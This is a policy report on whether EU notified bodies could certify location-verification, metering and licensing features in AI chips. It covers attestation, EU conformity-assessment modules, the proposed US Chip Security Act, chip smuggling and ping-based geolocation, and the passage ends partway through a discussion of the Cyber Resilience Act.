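# Could notified bodies verify governance features built into AI chips?

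## What the chip features are and how notified bodies work

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that reports on or limits what people do with the chip, for a policy purpose. Current proposals are for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that an EU member state has designated to check certain products against a particular law before they go on sale. Notified bodies already assess lifts, pacemakers and gas boilers, but none certifies hardware-enabled mechanisms in AI chips. Whether they could depends partly on the chips and partly on the law the bodies work under.

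### Three features of AI chips

People who want to govern AI look to chips because, unlike data and algorithms, advanced chips are hard to copy, and only a handful of firms design and make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this difference. The report, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes features that would give governments and auditors a better view of AI development or let them enforce rules on it. Such proposals often include location verification, usage metering and licensing locks.

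Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale of how close they are to working: currently deployable, near-term (engineering left to do but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. The ratings are judgements based on the published literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. They are a fair guide to what engineers have built, but less reliable on whether a mechanism would withstand an attack.

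Location verification shows where a chip is, or at least where it cannot be. The United States and allied countries restrict exports of advanced AI chips, but sellers have few ways to know where a chip goes after resale. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports would let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips, and would give governments worried about smuggling through third countries less reason to restrict sales to those countries. The demand therefore comes mainly from export-control authorities, though chip companies that want to keep customers may also be interested. Location verification is the most mature of the three features. Ansari rates the software version, which times a chip's replies to distant servers, as near-term, and versions with strong tamper resistance in the hardware as requiring R&D.

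Usage metering counts the computation a chip performs in a form that others can rely on. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Regulators could use such a meter because they already write rules in that unit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers report their own training totals, and Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Current AI chips contain performance counters, but these were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. On Ansari's scale, a meter that resists tampering by the chip's owner still requires R&D. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of development,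 and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

A licensing lock limits or stops a chip unless it holds a valid authorisation, which expires and which the issuer can decline to renew. O'Gara and colleagues think locks could be useful if the risks from AI grow, in dealings with less trusted buyers, and in agreements between states that want assurance about each other. They also see a commercial motive for building controls into hardware, because some customers breach Nvidia's terms of sale by linking its gaming processors together for AI training. Ansari rates locks that can withstand a determined owner as requiring R&D, and he thinks the politics of remote disablement are harder than the engineering. A state that can switch off chips abroad has leverage over every country that imports them, and many of those countries would refuse to accept that.

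### Attestation and the key inside the chip

These features are of little use to an outside party unless the chip can produce a statement that the party has reason to believe. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. It relies on a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked long numbers. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them but not to produce new ones.

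At the factory, the maker fixes a private key in the chip, for instance by burning microscopic fuses, and certifies the matching public key. Each time the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the maker's signature on the firmware and loads only signed versions, a process called secure boot. To check the chip, a regulator sends it a new random number. The chip replies with an attestation report containing its identity, a digital fingerprint of its firmware and the same random number, all signed with the private key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and the fingerprint lets the regulator compare the firmware with an approved version. Much of this technology is already on sale. Ansari describes Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, as having keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot, and attestation reports that a protected area of a separate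 processor verifies.

A valid signature shows only that whatever signed the statement had the right key. If an attacker copies the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer in another country can answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats protection of the private key as the main security issue for location reports. A signature also doesn't make a reading accurate, since a chip with a faulty counter will put a valid signature on the wrong number.

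The owner also has physical access to the chip and may have good reasons to attack it. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share a machine, and Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that these protections do not secure the processor's operation against physical attack. He distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in the firmware and the licence checks. A well-funded group could infer a key from tiny variations in power draw, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks its licence. A state could cut into individual chips in a laboratory, which is slow and does not scale to thousands of units, or plant a weakness at the factory that affects an entire production run.

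Ansari proposes a standard under which tampering would cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance, and tampering by a state would leave traces. Chips may not meet even that standard for some time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of methods for checking on large-scale AI development, describes on-chip verification as facing "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". An assessor cannot test whether a chip is secure without knowing which attackers it must withstand. And because a key can leak before the chip leaves the factory, an assessor who examines only the finished chip will miss some of the ways attestation can fail.

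### From legal requirement to CE mark

EU product law splits the work of setting and checking requirements among legislators, standards organisations, manufacturers and assessors. The template is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a central part of the New Legislative Framework. Legislators copy its provisions into laws on particular products, such as lifts or radio equipment, and can depart from them where a sector needs something else. Manufacturers' obligations come from those laws, not directly from the Decision.

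Each of those laws contains essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve and mostly leave open how to achieve it. The European Parliament and Council wanted these requirements to be precise enough to be legally binding and to let someone assess a product against them even if no technical standard existed.

The technical detail normally goes into harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, and one of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes it. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can choose another technical solution, but they then have to explain in more detail how the product complies, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment*, an official guide for businesses. If a standard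 falls short of the legal requirements it is meant to cover, member states and the Commission can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its requirements. Legislators choose the procedure from a set of modules lettered A to H, taking into account the type of product, the risk, and the burden on manufacturers. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two of the standards organisations, sets out all the modules. Six of them cover most of what a chip assessment might involve.

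| Module | Stage | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, self-declaration | Design and production | Assesses its own design, controls its own production and signs for both | Nothing |
| B, type examination | Design | Submits technical documents, a specimen, or both | Examines them and issues a certificate for the type |
| C | Production, after B | Keeps its production in line with the certified type | Nothing in plain C; in the variant C2, it or an accredited in-house body tests samples at random intervals |
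| D | Production, after B | Runs a quality system for manufacturing and final inspection | Assesses the quality system |
| F | Production, after B | Keeps its production in line with the certified type | Examines every unit or a random sample |
| H, full quality assurance | Design and production | Runs a quality system that covers design as well as manufacturing | Assesses the quality system; in the variant H1, it also examines the design and certifies it |

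Module E is a version of module D that covers only final inspection and testing. In module G, the notified body verifies every unit without a certified type to compare it with.

These procedures produce different kinds of evidence. A type examination provides evidence about a design, and module F provides evidence about the units tested. An audit under module D or H provides evidence about an organisation, so any conclusion about a particular product depends on the organisation behaving the same way when auditors are not present. Module H1 adds a close examination of the design, but it still provides no certified specimen to compare with units from the production line later.

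According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies working under the EU's older medical-device directives insisted on full quality assurance for devices containing software, even where a manufacturer had chosen type examination or product verification. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessor has to look at how the company develops it and what the company does after release. The current medical-device rules no longer impose this, yet CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has gone back to type examination or product verification. A governance feature in a chip consists largely of firmware, so the same reasoning probably applies. An assessment would then focus more on auditing the chip company and provide less direct evidence about the chips.

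When the assessment is complete, the manufacturer draws up a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets all the applicable requirements, though people often take it for an official seal of approval. The manufacturer takes full responsibility for that claim. A notified body's identification number follows the mark only if the body took part in controlling production. A product that went through modules B and C therefore carries no number, even though a notified body issued a certificate for its design.

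### How an assessor becomes a notified body

The route usually begins with accreditation, in which a national accreditation body examines an assessor's competence. Each member state has one such body, a non-profit public authority. It judges assessors against international standards, with separate ones for product certifiers, management-system auditors, inspection bodies and testing laboratories. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe accreditation as the preferred way for a notified body to show its competence. All four authors work for the German accreditation body, so they know the system well and have a professional stake in it. The 2008 Decision does not make accreditation compulsory. A national authority may evaluate an assessor itself if it sends the evidence to the Commission and the other member states.

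The member state then notifies the assessor to the Commission and the other member states, hence the name "notified body". They have a short period to raise doubts about its competence. If nobody objects, the body can start work and offer its services throughout the Union. Each notification covers only a particular law and particular products, so a body notified for machinery cannot certify protective equipment until a member state notifies it for that as well. An assessor of AI chips would therefore need a separate notification, and an accreditation body would first need staff able to judge whether the assessor understands hardware attacks.

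A manufacturer that needs a notified body picks one from the Commission's public database, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The 2008 Decision requires notified bodies and their subcontractors and subsidiaries to meet common obligations. Its drafters said they added these obligations because the earlier criteria had not produced a uniformly high level of performance across the Union.

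### After the sale

Notified bodies mostly check products before they reach a buyer. Products already on the market are checked by market surveillance authorities, which are public bodies that each member state maintains and funds. An authority can demand the technical documents from the manufacturer, and it can ask every company in the supply chain where a product came from and who bought it. If a product fails to comply, the authority can have it corrected, withdrawn so that it goes no further down the supply chain, or recalled from the people who already own it. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product does not comply must also correct it, and must alert the authorities at once if the product presents a risk.

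How well this works depends on how thoroughly authorities check. In a coordinated sweep in 2026, authorities examined nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, and 42% fell short of the information rules, such as the requirement to name a responsible person in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The result doesn't measure how many of the products were unsafe, but it suggests that widespread non-compliance can persist even where detection is easy. Looking for a missing name on a web page is one of the easiest checks an authority can make. Detecting a disabled location report inside a data centre would be harder because it would take access, equipment and specialists.

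The framework is under revision. The Commission has grouped its reviews of the standards rules, the 2008 framework and the market surveillance rules as the European Product Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In a reply published by the European Parliament (2026), the Commission said it expected to publish proposals on the product framework and market surveillance in the third quarter of 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported on a draft that included a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. Both would affect who checks products after sale and how those checks are funded. Changes to the modules would take longer to have an effect because, as Jacobs and colleagues observe, legislators would have to write them into each product law.

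### A safety harness from design to sale

The EU's rules on personal protective equipment, for example, sort products into three categories by risk. For the lowest category, the manufacturer uses module A without involving anyone else. A full-body harness for people who work at height is in the highest category because a failure can kill, so the manufacturer must combine a type examination with either module C2 or module D.

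The company starts with the essential requirements: the harness must limit the drop, keep the braking force below the level that injures the wearer, and hold the wearer in a safe position afterwards. It designs the harness to the harmonised standard for full-body harnesses, which sets tests and pass marks for those requirements. It analyses the risks, compiles a technical file, chooses a notified body and sends it the file and specimens. The notified body reads the file and tests the specimens, for example by dropping a weighted dummy in the harness. If the design passes, the body issues a type-examination certificate. The company must tell the body about any later design change that could affect compliance.

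Suppose the company chooses module D. Auditors from a notified body visit the factory, look at how it controls webbing, stitching and final inspection, approve the quality system, and come back periodically. The company can then sign its declaration and affix the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number. It adds a serial or batch number and its own name and address. If it makes the harness outside the EU, the importer has to confirm that the assessment took place and that the documents exist. The distributor checks the mark and the instructions. Months later, a market surveillance authority may take a harness from a shop and test it.

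Almost everything in this sequence makes the assessor's job easier. The tests are physical and repeatable, and the harness does not receive updates. Its wearer also badly wants it to work, whereas a buyer of AI chips may want the location report or the lock to fail.

### No certificate without a requirement

Whether notified bodies could verify governance features in AI chips depends on whether the law sets requirements for those features. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product fulfils specified requirements, and a notified body can certify a product only against requirements set in law. The European Union warns businesses about assessors that issue "voluntary certificates" outside the area for which they are notified. It calls the practice misleading because such certificates have no legal standing as proof of compliance.

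A chip company could still hire the same organisation privately, as an ordinary laboratory, and get a competent report on its location feature. A US export-control authority might find that report useful. But the report would create no presumption of conformity with EU law and would not support a CE mark. If the feature later failed, that failure alone would not give a market surveillance authority grounds to pull the chips from the market.

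No EU law appears to require any of the three features at present. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to place duties on model developers, and its conformity assessments apply to high-risk AI systems, but it does not require chips to contain a meter. The EU's export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses require exporters to obtain an authorisation, but do not require features that would report on a chip after export. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, is the most relevant to the hardware and may cover some of the security functions on which attestation depends. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). However, the Act aims to make products secure against attackers, and a product can meet that aim without enforcing a policy on its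 own user.

Legislators could add a requirement, since the European Parliament and Council wrote the 2008 template to protect not only safety but also health, consumers, the environment and "other aspects of public interest". Drafting the requirement would be harder than fitting it within the template. A clause that a chip "shall report its location" gives an assessor almost nothing to test. The law or a standard would have to settle how precise the report must be, how often the chip must make it, how many false reports are tolerable, how many years the feature must last, and what skills and equipment to assume an attacker has. A laboratory could then test, for instance, whether an authorised party can rule out a list of countries as the chip's location, at a stated error rate, while a commercial attacker has physical access to the chip.

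The template also leaves out the chip's owner. It places duties on manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers and distributors. An importer or distributor that alters a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, but a data-centre operator that alters its own chips does not. Individual laws can go further. Under the AI Act, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system triggers a new conformity assessment even when the system stays with its current user. A chip law would need a similar rule and a way to detect modifications.

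Even under a well-drafted law, a certificate would be worth relying on only if four questions had good answers. The same questions apply to products that organizations in Europe and elsewhere have assessed for years, from implants to diesel cars, and the record of those assessments shows what the answers were.

1. Does the design work? Type examination and module H1 address this directly. For a governance feature, "works" has to include resisting the attacker that the requirement names.
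2. Does each unit match the design? The evidence comes from samples under C2, from audits of the factory under D or H, or from tests of the units themselves under F. With chips, the handling of private keys belongs under this question too.
3. Does it keep working after updates and in an owner's hands? New firmware can undo what the assessor examined, and an owner with a motive has years in which to try.
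4. Will someone find out and act if it does not? That takes an authority with the legal power to intervene, access to chips in use, and the skill to recognise a feature that has stopped working while its reports still look normal.

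## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have brought in large numbers. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, finds cases through trade records, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers abroad. Location verification would give BIS another source of leads, and Congress is considering a bill to require it.

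### How many chips reach China

The way companies sell AI chips makes them easy to divert. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and could be diverted at each sale.

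Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Any such total depends on a guess about undetected smuggling. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if those schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times the minimum if they account for a tenth. The research group Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by running many simulations based on the known cases. In one known case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China.

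Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also traced purchases by Chinese universities and routes through Southeast Asia.

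Epoch AI also discusses Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Huang (2026) testified in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. With working location verification, Megaspeed could have settled much of the question of whether chips had been diverted by showing that each one still responded from Malaysia.

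### How a reply limits the distance

Satellite positioning is a poor fit for this job. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals instead use ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The check has four steps:

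1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the public key that the chip's maker certified.
4. If the signature is valid, the landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

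Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The delay includes the journey in both directions, so the greatest possible distance is

d = 200 × T / 2,

where T is the round trip in milliseconds and d is in kilometres. If the reply takes 4 ms, the signal can have spent at most 2 ms travelling each way, which puts the chip within about 400 km of the landmark.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so a signal in fibre would need 19 ms to get there and back. Any valid reply that arrives sooner rules out Hainan and everywhere else in China that is at least as far away. The landmark doesn't have to be close to the chip, but the check shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a large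 circle. That is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank paper, concludes that it is precise enough for export controls.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond slightly favours the owner, because it assumes the signal travels through ordinary glass, where light moves more slowly than in air. A smuggler using a chain of radio links or newer hollow-core fibre could approach 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a chip that replies in 4 ms could be 600 km away, and a reply from Hainan could reach Kuala Lumpur in just under 13 ms. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether to assume that smugglers will go to such trouble.

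A long delay doesn't show that a chip is far away. Indirect cable routes and busy routers slow data down, so a chip in the next building might take 40 ms to answer. The formula then gives a circle with a radius of 4,000 km, which includes the chip's true location but also a good part of China. The owner can also delay the reply deliberately. But nobody can make a signal arrive earlier than physics allows, so a single fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. A landmark can therefore send many pings, keep only the fastest reply, and combine its result with those of other landmarks to find where the circles overlap. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall.

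The check works only if the chip alone can produce its signature. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in its place. Without the key, the computer has to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply. The cities are about 3,750 km apart, so this takes at least 37 ms, and the check does not clear the chip. If the smuggler has copied the key, the computer can sign the number itself and reply in 4 ms or less, and the landmark cannot detect that the chip is gone.

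The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports location verification, reports that engineers have demonstrated the protocol on Nvidia's H100 using the chip's existing attestation features. The demonstration shows that the chip can respond to a landmark server, but it provides little evidence about whether a determined owner could copy the chip's key. Researchers have extracted keys even from security chips that had passed certification.

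### What the Chip Security Act would require

The proposed Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a condition of exporting AI chips from the United States. The details below come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Despite the name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

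- regular on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location
- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

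The "attestations" in the amendment's second option are assurances from companies rather than signed messages from chips. A US-headquartered company would also have to keep secure control of its chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers, so an American cloud company in Germany might only have to give assurances while a reseller in Southeast Asia had to answer pings.

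Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it intends to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and one year to issue the final ones. Those rules could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, once they have had a reasonable time to check or repair it. That wording suits a ping-based system, in which a failed check justifies further investigation but doesn't establish smuggling.

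Nothing in the act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This matters to foreign buyers who fear that the US government could turn off their chips. The act also does not direct Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Companies could therefore comply sooner and at lower cost, but an assessor would have to work with whatever key storage the chips already have. If a laboratory found that owners could extract the key from a particular model, new firmware might not fix the problem, and the act would not direct Commerce to order a redesign.

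"Reliable verification" is also too vague for a laboratory to test against, though Commerce could define it more precisely in its final rules. A separate part of the act would require the department to study stronger mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more, and to estimate each time the cost of defeating them at scale. That estimate would be a good starting point for a test standard, but it could come a year after the first rules take effect.

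Commerce would judge whether the mechanisms work. It could verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the necessary information from companies throughout the supply chain. The act creates no certification body and gives private laboratories no formal role, though Commerce must consult hardware security experts, among others.

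The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finalise the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The estimate covers an earlier version of the bill, which a House committee approved in March, and doesn't mention a testing laboratory or a network of landmark servers. If Commerce wanted those, either companies would have to pay for them or Congress would have to provide more money.

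The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) said in November that the act was part of the negotiations. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members then still wanted the measures included in the final defence package, so Scott's support made inclusion more likely but did not guarantee it.

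### What CSET found on cost and limits

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious than most earlier work on the subject. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed whether pings, physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. All the other methods failed on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

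The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Because this result held across so many assumptions, it is fairly strong evidence about which method is cheaper per detection. It is weaker evidence about how much smuggling either method would stop, and Feldgoise considers the deterrent effect unknowable.

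CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS paper had estimated two years earlier that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million. CSET expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it also concludes that the method has major shortcomings that policymakers have not taken seriously enough. It recommends using physical inspections to follow up the leads. It also recommends that companies first try different methods, after which BIS could require the best ones.

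CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is the nearest thing to a notified body in the American proposals, but BIS would certify the operator of the servers and not the chips. That is much like an EU audit under module D or H, which assesses an organisation.

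### Nvidia's position and its own software

The chip industry has opposed the act, and the concessions in the June text suggest what worries companies. Commerce would have to consider the cost of stronger mechanisms, their effect on chip performance and the risk of new security flaws. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and Commerce's existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips.

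Nvidia's private view seems to have been more favourable. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had told Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's backers, that the act's tracking requirements were technically doable. Both positions could be sincere, since a company may be able to build a feature and still expect it to cost money and put off customers. "Doable" may also mean only that chips can answer pings, which the H100 demonstration had already made fairly clear. That would leave open how well the system would hold up against an owner who wants to cheat.

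By then Nvidia already had its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Stanciuc in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). It is free to use (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

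EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the software as combining data from the servers with communication delays. The owner controls the servers and might alter the data they report, but the delays are harder to fake. The tool makes large-scale location verification look practical, but an outside party would struggle to judge how reliable its results are. Nvidia designs the chips, writes the software and sells to the customers it is tracking, the sort of conflict that led CSET to recommend a third party. The new rule also applies only to neoclouds, and chips that smugglers have already moved are unlikely to be enrolled. Huang told the Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone.

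### What a laboratory could test

An assessor could learn a good deal from the chip, its firmware and the technical documents, so a type examination under module B would suit this work. The protocol is the easiest part to check. The assessor would confirm that every random number is unpredictable and that the chip's signature covers it. An owner who could predict the numbers could have the chip sign a year's worth of replies in advance, store them on a computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer later checks, and ship the chip to China.

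The laboratory would need to test key storage by attacking it. Its engineers would spend a set number of weeks trying to extract the key, and would report what equipment and skill they needed. They would also try to install altered firmware, as well as old firmware that carries the maker's genuine signature but has a known flaw. If the chip accepts the old version, an attacker could exploit the flaw without forging a signature.

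The laboratory could measure timing error too. A chip needs some time to sign its reply, and an operator may want to subtract that time so that the circle is no larger than necessary. With a processing time of p milliseconds, the formula becomes

d = 200 × (T − p) / 2.

If the operator subtracts 1 ms too much for signing time, the circle shrinks by 100 km and may exclude the chip's real location. An owner might cause this by making the chip sign faster than it did in the laboratory. Subtracting nothing is safer, but slow signing then makes the check less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 1.5 ms, including signing time, to rule out China. A certificate could state the chip's shortest and typical signing times, which the operator could use to work out where the check is precise enough.

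These tests cover the design and the specimens. To find out whether each unit matches them, an assessor would also have to audit the factory, especially the process that puts a private key in each chip and adds the matching public key to the maker's list. If an employee added a false key to the list, an ordinary computer could pass as a chip that never existed, or as a replacement for one that had gone missing. Firmware updates are another difficulty because they can change how the chip replies. The maker could keep the signing code small and separate so that most updates don't change it, and return to the assessor when one does.

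### What depends on the running service

The reliability of location verification depends largely on equipment outside the chip. The landmark servers must be where the operator claims they are and have accurate timers, because an error of 1 ms moves the distance limit by 100 km. They must also be secure, since anyone who took control of one could approve any reply. An assessor could inspect the servers when the service starts, but would have to return regularly and monitor changes between visits. Auditors of quality systems do similar work, but they normally audit the product's manufacturer, and CSET wants a different organisation to run these servers.

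The service also needs a register of owners and approved locations. A ping from Malaysia reveals a problem only if the register shows that the chip should be in Japan. Because chips change hands, CNAS (2025), a US think tank, suggested that BIS require companies to notify it of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership. An auditor could compare a sample of entries with invoices and with the chips on the racks. That would reveal careless record-keeping, but a reseller involved in smuggling could supply false invoices, and the auditor might never see the building where the chips ended up.

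When a chip stops responding, somebody has to visit the site to find out why. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the act refers to "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. A company that knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive, or borrow chips to fill empty racks. Inspectors can reduce that risk by arriving at short notice and having the chips in the racks sign new random numbers while they watch. They need permission to enter the building, which for US officials abroad usually requires the host government's cooperation. A European notified body would have even weaker grounds for entry, because its contract is with the manufacturer and the chips may by then belong to someone else.

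## The Cyber Resilience Act as a route for AI chips

European notified bodies certify products only against EU law, so they will gain no role from the Chip Security Act if Congress passes it. The closest EU law is the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. This covers AI chips, and the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which Commission staff wrote for companies, lists integrated circuits as an example. It is less clear whether a notified body would have to examine an AI chip, and whether that examination would cover a governance feature.

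### Which chips the Act covers

The Act applies only to products supplied on the EU market. It does not cover a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a reseller in Malaysia and then to China. A European certificate could still be informative elsewhere, since chip companies sell many of the same designs worldwide.

The Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and products specifically designed to process classified information. According to the European Commission, dual-use products, which have both civilian and defence applications, remain covered unless they are modified exclusively for those excluded purposes. An ordinary AI chip therefore remains covered when an army buys it. Adding a location feature to support export controls would probably not change that, because the chip would still be a commercial product. A batch with special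 firmware for an intelligence agency would be excluded.

Most of the Act's obligations apply from 11 December 2027, and they cover units sold before then only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The FAQs give the example of a television sold in mid-2027. An update that fixes crashing apps is not a substantial modification, but an update that lets the television control other devices in the home is, and the manufacturer must then make the television comply. A firmware update that added location reporting to older AI chips might count as a substantial modification for the same reason. That would give chip companies an incentive to put such features only in new models.

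### How to classify an AI accelerator

Most products fall into a default category with the lightest assessment. The Act subjects "important" products, divided into classes I and II, and "critical" products to stricter procedures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the technical descriptions of the important and critical categories. A product belongs to one of these categories only if its core functionality matches that category's description. A smartphone contains an operating system and often a password manager, which are both important products when sold separately, but neither is the phone's core functionality, so the phone generally stays out of both categories.

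A data-centre accelerator similar to Nvidia's H100 does large amounts of arithmetic in parallel for a separate central processor. It also has a private key, secure boot and a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine. The Cyber Resilience Act does not mention graphics processors or AI accelerators, so how the Act treats such a chip depends on how well the chip fits more general descriptions.

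One candidate is the class I entry for microprocessors with security-related functionalities. These are integrated circuits that perform "central processing functions" and rely on external memory and peripherals. Engineers usually reserve "central processing" for the chip that runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerator, which suggests that the entry does not cover accelerators. The entry fits better when a central processor and an accelerator share one package.

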